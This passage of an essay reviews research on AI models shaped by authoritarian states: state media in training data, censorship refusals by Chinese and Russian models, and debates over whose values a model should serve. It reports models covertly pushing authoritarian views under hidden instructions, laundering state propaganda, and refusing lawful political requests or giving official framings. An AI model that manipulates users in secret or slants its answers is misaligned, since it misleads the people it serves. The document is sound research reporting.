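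States have needed citizens to work, pay taxes and fight. A government that wants skilled workers has to run schools, and one that wants people to pay taxes willingly has to give them something in return. Kulveit and colleagues attribute much of what states do for their people to these needs, as well as to elections. A dictator can do without elections, but he still needs police and soldiers, and they can refuse. In Romania in December 1989, the army stopped defending Nicolae Ceaușescu, and his rule ended within hours.

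AI could weaken this dependence. If machines did most of the work, governments could raise money by taxing the profits and would have less reason to educate their people or keep them healthy. They could use AI surveillance to find the organizers of a protest before it began, and autonomous weapons would carry out orders to fire that soldiers might refuse. Democracies would face the same pressures, but citizens of autocracies could lose more of their influence because they have no vote.

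Kulveit and colleagues compare this future with rentier states, which get much of their income from sources such as oil and depend less on taxing their citizens. The comparison supports only part of the argument. Gulf monarchies have been slow to share power, but they spend heavily on their citizens' housing, health care and public-sector jobs, so a state that doesn't need its people's labor may still look after them. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil. In a 2011 study that followed countries over many decades, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found no general tendency for oil to make governments more authoritarian. But oil states still need human soldiers and police, and a state with advanced AI might not.

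AI would probably affect responsiveness first in places like the county web forums, where officials answered more often when a resident hinted at acting with his neighbors. That hint would be much less effective if software could identify the neighbors and send police to visit them first. The threat to report officials to their superiors would work only as long as the superiors wanted to hear about hardship in the counties, and they would have less reason to if their revenue no longer came from the people who work there.

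## Tests of whose values state-shaped AI models express

Some governments already influence what AI models tell their citizens. A model is state-shaped if a government's requirements or control of the media affect its training data or permitted answers. Chinese models qualify because they need regulators' approval. An American model can partly qualify if it learned Chinese from web text that includes many state newspaper articles.

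To find out whose values a state-shaped model expresses, researchers need the government's position on a question, citizens' answers to it and the model's answer. The useful questions are those on which government and citizens differ, since a Chinese model that praises patriotism, for example, could be following either. Researchers have mostly compared two of the three at a time, so a full comparison requires combining separate studies.

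### Moral questions

Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, compared models with citizens. They tested ten models from Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, and ten from American companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models answered two questionnaires for which human answers already existed:

- **Moral Foundations Questionnaire 2.0:** people rate how well 36 statements describe them, from 1 to 5. The statements cover care, equality, reward according to merit, loyalty, authority and purity. One is "I think children should be taught to be loyal to their country". The comparison group was 517 Chinese and 515 American participants.
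- **World Values Survey:** people rate how justifiable an action is, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). Haslett and colleagues used 19 of these questions, on actions such as divorce and euthanasia, with answers from 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 Americans.

Each model answered every question 20 times in English and 20 times in Chinese. The researchers then repeated this after telling the model that it was Chinese, and again after telling it that it was American.

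Some people give high ratings to everything, so the researchers first rescaled each set of answers to have an average of zero. They then calculated the cosine similarity between a model's answers and each person's. It is 1 when two sets of answers rise and fall together exactly, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. After the rescaling, it equals the ordinary correlation between the two sets. These made-up ratings show how it works:

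| Action | Model | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divorce | 9 | 8 | 3 |
| Corporal punishment | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Casual sex | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| **Similarity to the model** | | **1** | **−0.87** |

The model rates everything one point higher than Person A does, but the pattern of ratings is the same, so their similarity is 1. Person B's overall level is closer to Person A's than the model's is, but B finds corporal punishment more acceptable than divorce, so B's similarity to A is strongly negative.

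All twenty models answered more like the American participants than the Chinese ones. The average similarity between a model and a person was about 0.2 on the moral questionnaire and 0.4 on the World Values Survey. Similarity was lower for Chinese participants than for Americans, by about 0.18 on the questionnaire and 0.3 on the survey. This gap was about the same for Chinese and American models on the questionnaire, and only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models on the survey. Asking in Chinese, or telling a model that it was Chinese, moved its answers toward those of Chinese participants by at most about 0.04.

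Care accounted for about a third of the gap on the moral questionnaire, more than any of the other five values. Americans and models rated the statements about care higher than any others, while Chinese participants gave them average ratings. Loyalty and authority, which a one-party state might be expected to emphasize, did not cause the gap, and leaving them out made it wider. On the survey, Chinese participants found homosexuality and casual sex less justifiable than Americans and the models did. They found it more justifiable to use corporal punishment or to take government benefits without being entitled to them.

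These results are more surprising in light of the government's position. Chinese law has forbidden violence against children in the home since 2016, and the state opposes benefit fraud. On those two questions the models are closer to official policy than the Chinese public is, although they probably didn't get their answers from Chinese law. On homosexuality, which Chinese regulators keep off television, the models match neither the government nor the average citizen. Chinese models rated homosexuality as slightly more justifiable than American models did.

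Haslett and colleagues can only guess at the causes because companies keep their training data secret. About half the text on the web is in English, and some Chinese developers may have trained their models on the output of American ones. Developers also train models to be harmless, which would raise their ratings for care. Chinese models are required to uphold core socialist values, but this had not made them answer like Chinese people on these questions.

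The comparison has several limits. Haslett and colleagues left out the survey's questions on security and political regimes because it has no Chinese answers to some of them, so their result shows nothing about politics. Averages also hide disagreement among Chinese people. On the moral questionnaire, the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese participants' answers. A model that must reply with a single number may also behave differently in conversation. In *AuAu*, a test of authoritarian attitudes, Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026) found that models' answers on a fixed scale did not predict what they wrote in response to realistic requests. The correlation was 0.01, compared with 0.65 when the models explained their answers in full. Both figures are rough because they rest on only 14 models.

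A model that expresses American values could still predict what Chinese people think. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is DeepSeek a New Voice Among LLMs in Public Opinion Simulation?*, tested this by giving models the age, gender, income and education of 2,000 people from a large Chinese online survey and asking them to predict each person's answers. One question was whether a rich person deserves better medical services, with four possible answers. DeepSeek-V3 was right about 36 percent of the time overall but only 14 percent of the time for people on low incomes, which is worse than random guessing. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 was right 55 percent of the time for the same group, but it gave nearly all of them the same answer. Prompts in Chinese improved most models' predictions on this question but not consistently on others.

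### State media in training data

Results differ for political questions. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports six linked studies. The researchers first searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a large public collection of web text for training language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. They looked for passages that matched news the state had scripted or curated, and found them in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent, about 41 times the rate for Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, up to 24 percent had matches.

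Companies could have filtered this material out before training their models, so the researchers gave commercial models the first half of distinctive phrases from state media. The models completed them correctly 3 to 10 percent of the time, at least as often as they completed phrases from ordinary Chinese web pages. Their training data therefore probably included state media, or pages that repeated it. The co-author Solomon Messing later repeated the test with 2,000 phrases on current models, which completed them far more often.

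To test cause and effect, the researchers then took Llama-2-13b, a Meta model that anyone can download and modify, and trained it further on Chinese state media. After only 6,400 documents, its answers to Chinese questions about the country's leaders and institutions were more favorable to the government than the original model's nearly 80 percent of the time. Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026) adds that other Chinese text had a smaller effect, so the change did not come simply from reading more Chinese. In an example from Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the model replied in Chinese before the extra training that China was an autocratic country, and afterwards that it was a democratic country whose socialist system fully reflected people's democracy.

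This experiment is the strongest evidence in the six studies that state media can change a model's answers, but it doesn't show how much state media has changed ChatGPT's. The researchers point out that the text a model is trained on last influences it most, and in ordinary training state media is mixed with a vast amount of other text.

Two more studies looked for the same effect in commercial models by asking questions about China's leaders and institutions in both Chinese and English. Nine people compared pairs of answers without knowing which language each had come from, and judged the Chinese one more favorable in 75.3 percent of comparisons. The pattern also appeared with questions from real users and with questions about Russia and North Korea.

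The last study compared 37 countries, each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of its language, so most text in that language comes from one country's media. The researchers asked models about each country's politics in its own language and in English. *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that they measured media freedom by the World Press Freedom Index. The less free a country's media, the more the answers in its own language favored its rulers. Where the press was free, language made little difference. When Messing and colleagues repeated the test on 38 countries with newer models, the correlation between press freedom and pro-government answers was −0.89, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

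Waight and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison between countries shows only a correlation. Countries with little press freedom also tend to have fewer critics writing in the national language, partly because critics are afraid. If citizens hide their opinions online, a model could become more favorable to the government even if the web contained no state newspapers. The government would still have influenced the model, but by frightening citizens into withholding their opinions rather than through state media.

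These studies also compare a model's answers in two languages with each other, not with citizens' opinions. A Chinese answer that is warmer toward Xi Jinping than the English one may be closer to what Chinese people think. The 2020 list experiments estimated his support at 65 to 70 percent, and a chatbot relying on American newspapers might guess much lower. The difference between languages therefore shows that a model's answer depends on who controls the media, but not which answer better reflects public opinion.

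State influence is also harder to notice in a chatbot's answer than in a newspaper. A reader of the *People's Daily* knows who publishes it, but a model can repeat the newspaper's account in a neutral tone without naming the source. The researchers call this laundering. They found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence models this way, but they expect governments to try.

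Models also draw on state media when they search the web to answer a question. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) examined 2,961 citations in AI systems' answers to questions in the national languages of 16 countries. The systems cited state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with the same share of readers. With readership figures from the analytics company Ahrefs, however, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The systems also cited Chinese state-controlled outlets 2.5 times as often in answers to Mandarin questions as in answers to English ones.

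### Questions that Chinese models avoid

Regulators can also require developers to keep a model from answering certain questions. Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu (not the Xu who co-authored Pan's surveys) studied such restrictions in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026). They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, four of them Chinese, and asked each question up to 100 times. The questions came from Human Rights Watch reports, events censored on social media, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually.

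When asked in Chinese, Baichuan refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. The American models refused 0 to 2.8 percent of the time. The Chinese models also tended to give shorter answers, even when they did not refuse.

Pan and Xu also counted answers that left out the key facts entirely. DeepSeek's rate was about 22 percent, compared with 6 to 10 percent for OpenAI's models, although Baichuan and ChatGLM did no worse than OpenAI's at 8 percent. These answers went wrong in three ways:

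- **Disputing the question:** a model replied that no official information in China showed that Wei Jingsheng was a democracy activist. He spent many years in prison for his activism.
- **Avoiding the point:** a model described China's management of the internet without mentioning the system that blocks foreign websites.
- **Inventing an answer:** a model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons.

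The restrictions can also affect harmless questions. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because rocks nearby carry an inscription praising Mao Zedong.

Pan and Xu considered whether something other than regulation could explain the results. Chinese models might refuse because censors had already removed these subjects from their training text. If that were the whole explanation, switching to English should remove most of the difference between Chinese and foreign models. Each model refused more often in Chinese, but the gap between Chinese and foreign models was much larger than the gap between languages. Chinese developers might also have less money or different customers, but that should make their models do badly on all subjects. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions.

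The timing also fits the regulatory explanation. The version of ChatGLM that Pan and Xu tested came out before the 2023 rules and refused least, though its team's academic origins may also explain its openness. Pan and Xu do not claim to have shown that regulation caused the refusals, because they compared existing models and could not change the rules that applied to them. Regulation is still the most plausible explanation, since the rules require roughly the behavior they found.

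### The same request in a different country

A model that refuses many political questions may just be cautious. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in September 2026 by changing only the place in each request. For example, a user might ask for help with a petition in Beijing, in Washington or in an invented town. The 216 political requests were all lawful and nonviolent. Half asked for help organizing other people, and half only for help expressing an opinion. The requests were also split evenly between supporting and opposing the government.

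| Share of English requests refused | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86% | 24% | 29% |
| Four American models | 23% | 0% | 0.3% |

Kimi, a Chinese model, gave a user practical advice on organizing a petition in a Canadian city. When Liu and colleagues changed only the place names to Chinese ones, Kimi refused and pointed the user to official channels. General caution cannot explain the difference. The American models showed a weaker version of the same pattern. This might reflect their training data or concern for the safety of users in China, but the study did not test either explanation.

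The kind of activity also mattered. These figures for the Chinese models are averages across all three settings:

| Share of English requests refused | Supporting the government | Opposing the government |
|---|---|---|
| Expressing an opinion | 24% | 42% |
| Organizing other people | 54% | 66% |

Chinese models refused to help organize peaceful support for a government more often than they refused to help criticize one. Earlier experiments found a similar pattern among China's human censors, who removed posts about collective action whether or not they favored the government. Organizing something without political content raised refusals by only 8 points. Requests to organize also raised refusals among American models, by 14.5 points compared with 27 for Chinese models.

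A model that refuses to help organize rallies does not serve a loyal citizen who wants to hold a patriotic one, even though the citizen and the government agree about patriotism. The refusal follows another of the government's priorities, preventing people from organizing independently. Researchers would miss this if they measured a model's agreement with its government only by how much it praised the leaders.

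Human censors may tolerate some criticism because it informs officials about problems, as the county web forums do. The models allowed much less. They refused 86 percent of the requests set in China, half of which only involved expressing an opinion. Even if they refused every request to organize, they must have refused at least 72 percent of the requests to express an opinion. The models could tell the two apart. When Liu and colleagues asked them to classify the requests, three of the four classified criticism as something other than organizing about 95 percent of the time, and the fourth refused to classify some requests. Developers may have set broad limits because they could lose their license over a forbidden answer, while an unnecessary refusal usually has little consequence for them.

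In Chinese, asking for help with organizing had almost the same effect as in English, at 29 points. The gap between requests set in China and abroad was smaller than in English, at about 20 points instead of 62. But 23 percent of the political answers in Chinese were evasive, compared with 2 percent in English. In these answers, the models gave heavily qualified advice or sent people to official channels without openly refusing. Counting only refusals in English would therefore give a misleading picture of what Chinese citizens encounter.

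Liu and colleagues found weaker evidence that, compared with American models, Chinese models in general refuse political requests more than other sensitive ones. The difference was 18 points, but it could easily be chance with only four models on each side, and it vanished when they left out two of the American models. The experiment that changed only the setting is better evidence because it compares each model with itself, but it cannot show whether a filter, the training data or a developer's instructions caused the refusals.

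### Refusals give way to official accounts

In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked nine models, seven of them Chinese, to describe 200 images on subjects such as Taiwan, Xinjiang and the 1989 protests. They asked for descriptions in both languages and also asked some questions without images. Two AI judges checked each answer for refusals and, separately, for official framing, meaning descriptions that support the government's account, such as calling the detention camps in Xinjiang vocational training centers. On a sample of answers, the judges agreed with the majority of three human experts 89 percent of the time.

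Asking in Chinese roughly tripled the odds of official framing in every model, including the two that were not Chinese. Tripling the odds would raise a rate of 10 percent to 25 percent. Chinese models also used official framing more than the others, by a factor of 1.6 to 3.2 depending on the judge. Across four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, refusals fell while official framing rose. The generations also differ in size and design, so changes in political training may not explain the whole trend.

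China's approval procedure could encourage this change, because it limits how often a model may refuse ordinary political questions. A developer can meet that limit by training the model to give the official answer. A fluent official answer leaves users worse off in one respect than a refusal, which at least shows them that something is missing, so they can look elsewhere.

DeepSeek V4 Pro, a 2026 model, gives the official answer in English as well as in Chinese. Of the nine current models Messing compared, it was the most favorable to China in both languages. Its English answers used phrases such as "whole-process people's democracy", a term used in the State Council's white paper.

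### Russian and Gulf models

Researchers have tested Russian and Gulf models much less. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models in late 2024, including three from Russia (GigaChat, YandexGPT and Vikhr) and two from the Gulf (Jais from the United Arab Emirates and Silma from Saudi Arabia). They asked each model to describe 3,991 politically relevant people, using prompts that didn't mention politics. Then, in a new conversation, they asked the same model how positive its description had been.

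Answers in Russian were more critical of the West than answers in other languages. Jais and Silma were at the conservative and nationalist end of the range. American models answering in English were more favorable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models answering in Chinese, which were more favorable to Soviet, Russian, North Korean and Chinese leaders.

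Models under the same government also differed, so a government's rules leave companies some choice. Baidu's model was more favorable to people associated with central planning, and Alibaba's to people associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu builds for the domestic market and Alibaba for an international one.

*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that GigaChat and YandexGPT refused to answer questions about political figures unusually often, and more often in Russian. Google's Gemini app also refused more often than other Western models. Some of GigaChat's refusals may come from software around the model, since *GigaChat Family* (2025), a paper by its developers, describes a "censorship filter" in the service that other companies use to access it. An organization that ran an open version without the filter might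 get different answers.

Russia's values test will not begin until 2027, so these results show how the models behaved before any such requirement. They would be a useful baseline if researchers repeated the same tests on models that had passed Russia's.

The Gulf evidence includes one test with an official position built into it. *Jais 2* (2026) presents a newer Arabic model in the same family. Its safety evaluation checks whether an answer confirms "the country's narrative" and affirms the country's sovereign rights and historical claims, especially in disputes over territory and natural resources. Citizens may well support their country's territorial claims, but the evaluation uses the national narrative as its standard without surveying them. None of the studies of Russian and Gulf models compared the models' answers with those of Russian, Emirati or Saudi citizens.

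### Authoritarian attitudes in general

Models from authoritarian countries do not reliably express authoritarian attitudes. The AuAu test by Einwiller and colleagues covered 17 models from China, Russia, Europe and the United States. The models answered 15 questionnaires that psychologists use to measure support for obedience, conventional norms and harsh treatment of people the authorities condemn. They also chose what to do in 120 imagined situations and wrote responses to 1,000 realistic requests on political issues.

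When models explained their answers to the questionnaires, Russia's GigaChat had the highest rate of authoritarian answers, at 79 percent, though with a wide margin of error. Two other Russian models, YandexGPT and QVikhr, had among the lowest rates, at 15 and 17 percent, as did China's DeepSeek, at 17 percent. America's Grok and Europe's EuroLLM both gave authoritarian answers 52 percent of the time. On the realistic requests, rates fell to between about 1 and 8 percent. Einwiller and colleagues concluded that a model's country of origin did not predict how authoritarian its answers were.

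Each model also received instructions, hidden from users, to promote authoritarian views secretly. Fifteen of the 17 became more authoritarian, all except Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and YandexGPT. Any company or government that offers a chatbot can write such instructions, so a test of the underlying model may not show how the product that citizens use behaves.

The AuAu results are compatible with the evidence of censorship because they concern a different question. A model can reject the statement that children should learn obedience above all and still refuse to discuss Liu Xiaobo. AuAu also used only English prompts, and the language of a prompt can change a model's answers. In *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2026) asked eight American, Chinese and European models 39 questions about the leader of each of 197 countries. In English, the models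 generally preferred democratic leaders. In Mandarin, they were more favorable to authoritarian ones, even though most of the models came from American companies. AuAu's questionnaires also come from Western psychology, and its human annotators shared a cultural background, so other researchers might classify some of the answers differently.

### Comparing government, citizens and models

China is the only country with enough evidence for even a rough comparison of all three. The table combines these tests with the surveys of Chinese citizens.

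| Subject | Government's position | Citizens' answers | Models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporal punishment | Forbids violence against children at home | More accepting than Americans | Closer to Americans |
| Homosexuality | Legal, but regulators keep it off television | Less accepting than Americans | Closer to Americans; Chinese models slightly more accepting than American ones |
| Expressing views on policy | Allowed within limits | Almost 60% of urban internet users favored it, whether the views were positive or negative | Chinese models refused at least 72% of English requests to express an opinion on Chinese politics |
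| China's system of government | Not open to challenge | In 2020, 86% called it best when asked directly, and just over half by list experiment | More favorable in Chinese than in English |
| The 1989 killings | A banned subject | No reliable survey | Chinese models often refuse such subjects or give the official account |

On free expression, Chinese models are closer to the government than to the citizens surveyed, although the comparison is loose because a refusal to help is different from an opinion that speech should be restricted. On homosexuality, the models match neither the government nor the citizens. To make a model represent Chinese people, a developer would therefore have to move it away from the state's position on speech and perhaps away from American views on sexual morality. It is unclear whether a developer should make the second correction, because the surveys measure citizens'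 present attitudes, which may differ from their idealized values.

Estimates of public support for the system of government differ by more than 30 points, so nobody can say how far the models' answers are from public opinion. There is no measure of public opinion on the 1989 killings to compare the answers with. Surveyors avoid the subjects that censors control most tightly, so public opinion is least known on the subjects where governments have the most reason to influence a model's answers.

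The problem is worst for minorities. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a collection of 118 million state media articles, found that state media makes up as much as 17.8 percent of all web text in Uyghur. A model trained on that text learns a large part of its Uyghur from governments, and surveys reach too few Uyghurs to show how far its answers differ from their views.

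## What serving citizens means when government and population disagree

A developer who knew exactly where a government and its citizens disagreed would still have to decide whose side a model should take. A promise to serve the country's citizens does not settle this, because it can mean at least four things:

- obeying their government, on the assumption that it speaks for them
- following their expressed wishes, meaning what they say they want now
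- promoting their interests, such as health, income and safety, whether or not they ask for this
- serving their idealized values, or what they would want on reflection

All four lead to the same action on many subjects, such as helping a city supply clean water, but to different actions in disputes like those over China's Covid policy and Iran's headscarf law.

### China's zero-Covid policy

From 2020 the Chinese government tried to stamp out every outbreak of Covid with lockdowns, quarantine and mass testing. In May 2022, after a chaotic lockdown in Shanghai, Xi Jinping said that persistence was victory. That November a fire killed at least ten people in Urumqi, a city under lockdown, and protests spread across the country. The government officially ended the policy on 7 December. China Media Project's *Optimization, Another Word for Messy* (2023) describes an official commentary from 31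 December that said "the wise change with the times" and presented all three years as scientific and responsive leadership.

An AI that obeyed the government would have defended lockdowns in October and their removal in December, both times in the people's name, whether or not public opinion had changed.

Doshay, Guang and colleagues, in *How (Un)popular is COVID-Zero?*, surveyed Chinese people about the zero-COVID policy in October and November 2022, before the protests. Almost 80 percent of those who had been through a long quarantine at home wanted at least a slight change in the policy, compared with 64 percent of those who had not. Most people in both groups wanted to change the details, and few wanted to drop the policy.

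Wang (2023), in *How Chinese attitudes toward COVID-19 policies changed between June and early December*, surveyed 450 people on 2 December 2022, when cities were already relaxing their rules. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated zero-Covid 5.1 on average and relaxation 3.8. A similar group in June had rated them 5.5 and 2.7. Opinion was moving toward relaxation, but the December group still preferred the policy that the government was abandoning.

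Both surveys used direct questions, so they cannot show how many people hid their opposition. Wang's respondents were also younger, more urban and better educated than the population as a whole. Younger people had less to fear from the virus, so older Chinese may have supported the policy even more strongly.

On this evidence, an AI that followed people's expressed wishes in November would have kept trying to contain the virus while correcting how officials went about it. Wan (2025), who compiled a record of 226 protest incidents, argues that the protesters too were mostly angry about arbitrary enforcement and did not want a new political system, though some called for Xi to step down. The government resisted such corrections and then dropped the policy almost overnight, so it probably went against majority opinion both times.

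To judge people's interests, an AI would have needed forecasts. Wang cites a simulation that estimated 1.6 million deaths in six months if China had let the Omicron variant spread from March 2022, about three-quarters of them among unvaccinated older people. After the policy ended, 80 to 90 percent of the population caught the virus within about two months. Hong Xiao and colleagues later estimated that about 1.9 million more people aged 30 and over died in those months than in normal times.

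An AI concerned with health would probably have urged officials to vaccinate older people first and then relax the rules in stages. But lockdowns also deprived people of wages, schooling and treatment for other illnesses. A forecast can estimate these losses, but someone still has to decide how to weigh one person's income against another's risk of death.

Neither survey measured what people would have wanted after hearing the forecasts and the arguments on both sides. Wang found that in June, people who spent more time on mainstream news, which follows the government's line, were more favorable to zero-Covid, while in December they were more favorable to relaxing the rules. Heavier users of WeChat, an app where people shared complaints and experiences, leaned toward whichever policy the government was not backing. These links were weak, and people may have chosen news that suited them. Even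 so, an AI estimating idealized values should give less weight to opinions that changed because the official message did.

*Doublespeak* documents how sharply official messages turned from strict controls to reopening, and a related survey experiment, *Twisted Tongue*, found that the contradictory arguments lowered people's ratings of the government's response. Some people seem to have changed their minds by learning from experience. Wang noticed that people on WeChat accepted the end of restrictions more readily once they or their friends had caught the virus and recovered.

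### Iran's compulsory headscarf

Iranian law has required women to cover their hair in public since 1983. In September 2022 a 22-year-old woman, Mahsa Amini, died after the morality police detained her over her headscarf, and security forces killed more than 500 people while crushing the protests that followed. The authorities then eased enforcement to avoid more unrest. The Korea Times' *Iran hesitates to enforce headscarf rules amid war, economic pressures* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes women sitting bareheaded in Tehran's cafes. Hard-liners demanded a clampdown, but other leaders feared unrest during the conflict with the United States. Gholam Ali Haddad Adel, the supreme leader's father-in-law, said that wartime conditions prevented the authorities from acting "as we ought to". Kaviani's *Where Did Iran's Hijab Police Go?* reports that morality police patrols have largely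 disappeared from the streets, but the law remains and the change is uneven.

An AI told to obey the Iranian government would have to choose between the written law and the officials who hold back from enforcing it. If it applied the law to every camera image, it would be stricter than Iran's police and would remove the discretion that has helped avoid another revolt.

Some of the best evidence of what Iranians want comes from their government. *Iran*, from the Washington research institute AGSIW, traces the official polling to a law passed in 2000 and argues that the Islamic Republic has always watched for changes in public values that might threaten it. The culture ministry classified its latest results, but someone leaked part of them to BBC Persian. AGSIW's *Official Government Poll* reports that 45 percent disagreed with the statement "All women must wear the hijab" and 41 percent agreed.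 Asked how they dealt with women who did not wear one, 38 percent said they had no problem with them and 46 percent said they disapproved but did not interfere, so many Iranians who favor the hijab leave other women alone.

Two sets of independent surveys of Iranians differ widely on other matters, but both found majorities against the headscarf laws or their enforcement. GAMAAN, a foundation registered in the Netherlands, surveys Iranians anonymously online. In its polls from 2020 and 2022, 74 percent of women and 71 percent of men opposed the headscarf laws (Tony Blair Institute, *Protests and Polling Insights*; National Secular Society, *Poll*, 2022). University of Maryland surveys reported in CISSM's *The Raisi Period* found in 2024 that a clear majority thought nobody should confront women without a headscarf, and almost two-thirds rejected a police practice of treating uncovered hair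 as a traffic violation.

The Maryland researchers put support for replacing the Islamic Republic at about 16 percent in 2024, roughly unchanged since 2018. *Iranians’ Attitudes Toward the 2026 Protests and War* (Maleki 2026) reports that in GAMAAN's June 2026 survey, 47 percent considered regime change a precondition for any improvement, and only 13 percent preferred an Islamic Republic. The government killed thousands of protesters and fought a war between the two surveys, but those events do not explain most of the gap, because GAMAAN's figure for regime change was already about 42 percent a year before its June 2026 survey.

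GAMAAN finds respondents partly through tools for evading censorship, whose users may be unusually hostile to the government. Its researchers weight the answers to match the literate population, but weighting cannot fully correct for differences in political views. They argue in ThePrint that telephone and face-to-face polls exaggerate support for the government and make Iranians look implausibly alike. The criticisms of both methods are probably right. These surveys are not enough to establish how many Iranians want a new political system, but all of them, including the government's own, indicate that most people oppose punishing women over the headscarf.

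An AI that followed Iranians' expressed wishes would therefore not help enforce the headscarf law. It would not campaign against the headscarf either, since about two in five Iranians think all women must wear it.

An AI that promoted people's interests might advise a woman to cover her hair before visiting a government office, because officials could still punish her. That would protect her but also help the law work. Iran's judiciary chief also appeals to people's interests. The Jerusalem Post's *Iranian judiciary cracks down on hijab compliance* reports his claim that "nudity" in the streets distresses religious people. Their distress deserves some weight, but the ministry's poll shows that many who share it do not want his remedy.

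Support for the headscarf law has fallen even though the state has controlled schools and broadcasting for more than forty years, which is evidence against a cleric's possible reply that Iranians would accept the law if they understood their religion better. DW, the German broadcaster, reports that in official surveys the share of people who thought women should wear the chador, a full-length cloak, fell from 54 percent in 2006 to 35 percent in 2014. Some of the drop may reflect resentment of the police, so more women might choose to cover their hair if nobody forced them to. An AI serving idealized values would need to know what Iranians would think of the headscarf if it were no longer a test of loyalty.

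An unelected government is sometimes less conservative than an elected legislature. In 1999 the emir of Kuwait decreed that women could vote. Kuwait's elected assembly rejected the measure by 32 votes to 30 and accepted it only in 2005. An AI that followed the assembly rather than the emir in 1999 would have opposed votes for women. But only men had elected the assembly, so its vote did not show what Kuwaiti citizens as a whole wanted.

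### A policy with three levels of support

Suppose a government requires everyone to use a phone app that reports their location to the police, and says that the app reduces crime. When pollsters ask directly, 90 percent of citizens support the law. A list experiment, which hides each person's answer, estimates support at 65 percent. Researchers then invite a random sample of citizens to hear officials and critics, question them and debate in safety. Afterwards, 45 percent of the participants support the law, 35 percent oppose it and 20 percent are undecided.

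The first two figures are close to what Carter, Carter and Schick found for the Chinese government in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*. The third has no counterpart, since the Communist Party does not permit open debate about its rule. Chinese local governments have allowed debates on safer subjects. In 2005 the township of Zeguo invited randomly chosen residents to discuss thirty possible building projects. Support for sewage treatment rose over the day of discussion, and the township followed the residents' ranking of the projects.

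Out of 1,000 citizens, 900 say in public that they support the law, 650 support it in private and 450 support it after the debate. The 250 who say so only in public probably include some who are afraid and some who are being polite. The drop of 200 after the debate is a net change. Perhaps 260 supporters changed their minds while 60 other people came to support the law, so the critics did not necessarily win every argument.

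| Meaning of serving citizens | Figure that matters | If the AI runs the tracking system | If a citizen asks for help with a complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeying their government | None | Track everyone until the government changes its mind | Help only as far as the government allows |
| Following their expressed wishes | 65 percent, or 90 if the AI ignores fear | Run the system, with attention to the third who object | Help |
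| Promoting their interests | None directly | Run it only if the fall in crime outweighs the lost privacy and the risk of abuse | Help, and warn of any danger in complaining |
| Serving their idealized values | 45 percent, with people's reasons | Do not force it on everyone | Help, and explain the arguments on both sides |

For a standard based on citizens' expressed wishes, the difference between 90 percent support in public and 65 percent in private matters even though both are majorities. At 65 percent, there are 350 opponents per thousand people instead of 100. If the country's constitution required a two-thirds majority for such a law, the law would pass with the public level of support and fail with the private one.

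Support of 45 percent does not show that people would reject the tracker under their idealized values, since supporters still outnumber opponents. If 400 people took part in the debate, the margin of error would be about 5 points, so support could be as high as half. However, Yudkowsky would have an AI mostly leave things alone where people's considered wishes conflict, and requiring everyone to carry a tracker does the opposite. A voluntary app would give supporters much of what they want without forcing it on anyone else.

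Three of the four meanings of serving citizens lead to much the same answer for a citizen with a complaint. A chatbot can help one user criticize the law and another praise it, so it doesn't have to decide what the nation wants. That decision is harder to avoid when one system treats everyone alike, as a camera network does, or when the government forbids the chatbot from helping one side.

### Choices for an AI's target

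A developer's simplest option is to adopt the government's account of what its people value. This costs little, spares a foreign company from judging another country's politics and lets it stay in the market. Officials may also know more than any pollster about subjects such as hospitals. But China's zero-Covid reversal shows that an official account can change much faster than the people it describes, and Iranian officials' public statements conflict with figures that their own ministry collected and kept secret. A developer who accepts such accounts relies entirely on the party with the strongest motive to mislead.

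Developers can instead learn citizens' values from citizens themselves. An AI that could model each person's mind would not need anyone to speak for them, but today's developers have to use surveys, interviews and discussion. In *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* (2024), the political scientist Eddie Yang recommends "alignment assemblies", where ordinary citizens deliberate about what they want and help to train AI systems. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained a model on the result. In China or Iran, organizers would need official permission, and going ahead without it would put participants at risk. Participants would also bring the fears and gaps in knowledge that censorship has left them with.

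Developers could also treat the government's account as one piece of evidence, which other evidence can outweigh. How much it should count depends on how likely the government would be to make the same claim if it were false. For example, a developer might start out 50 percent confident that most citizens support a policy. If the government would announce majority support 95 percent of the time when it existed and 90 percent of the time when it did not, the announcement should raise the developer's confidence only to about 51 percent (0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90)).

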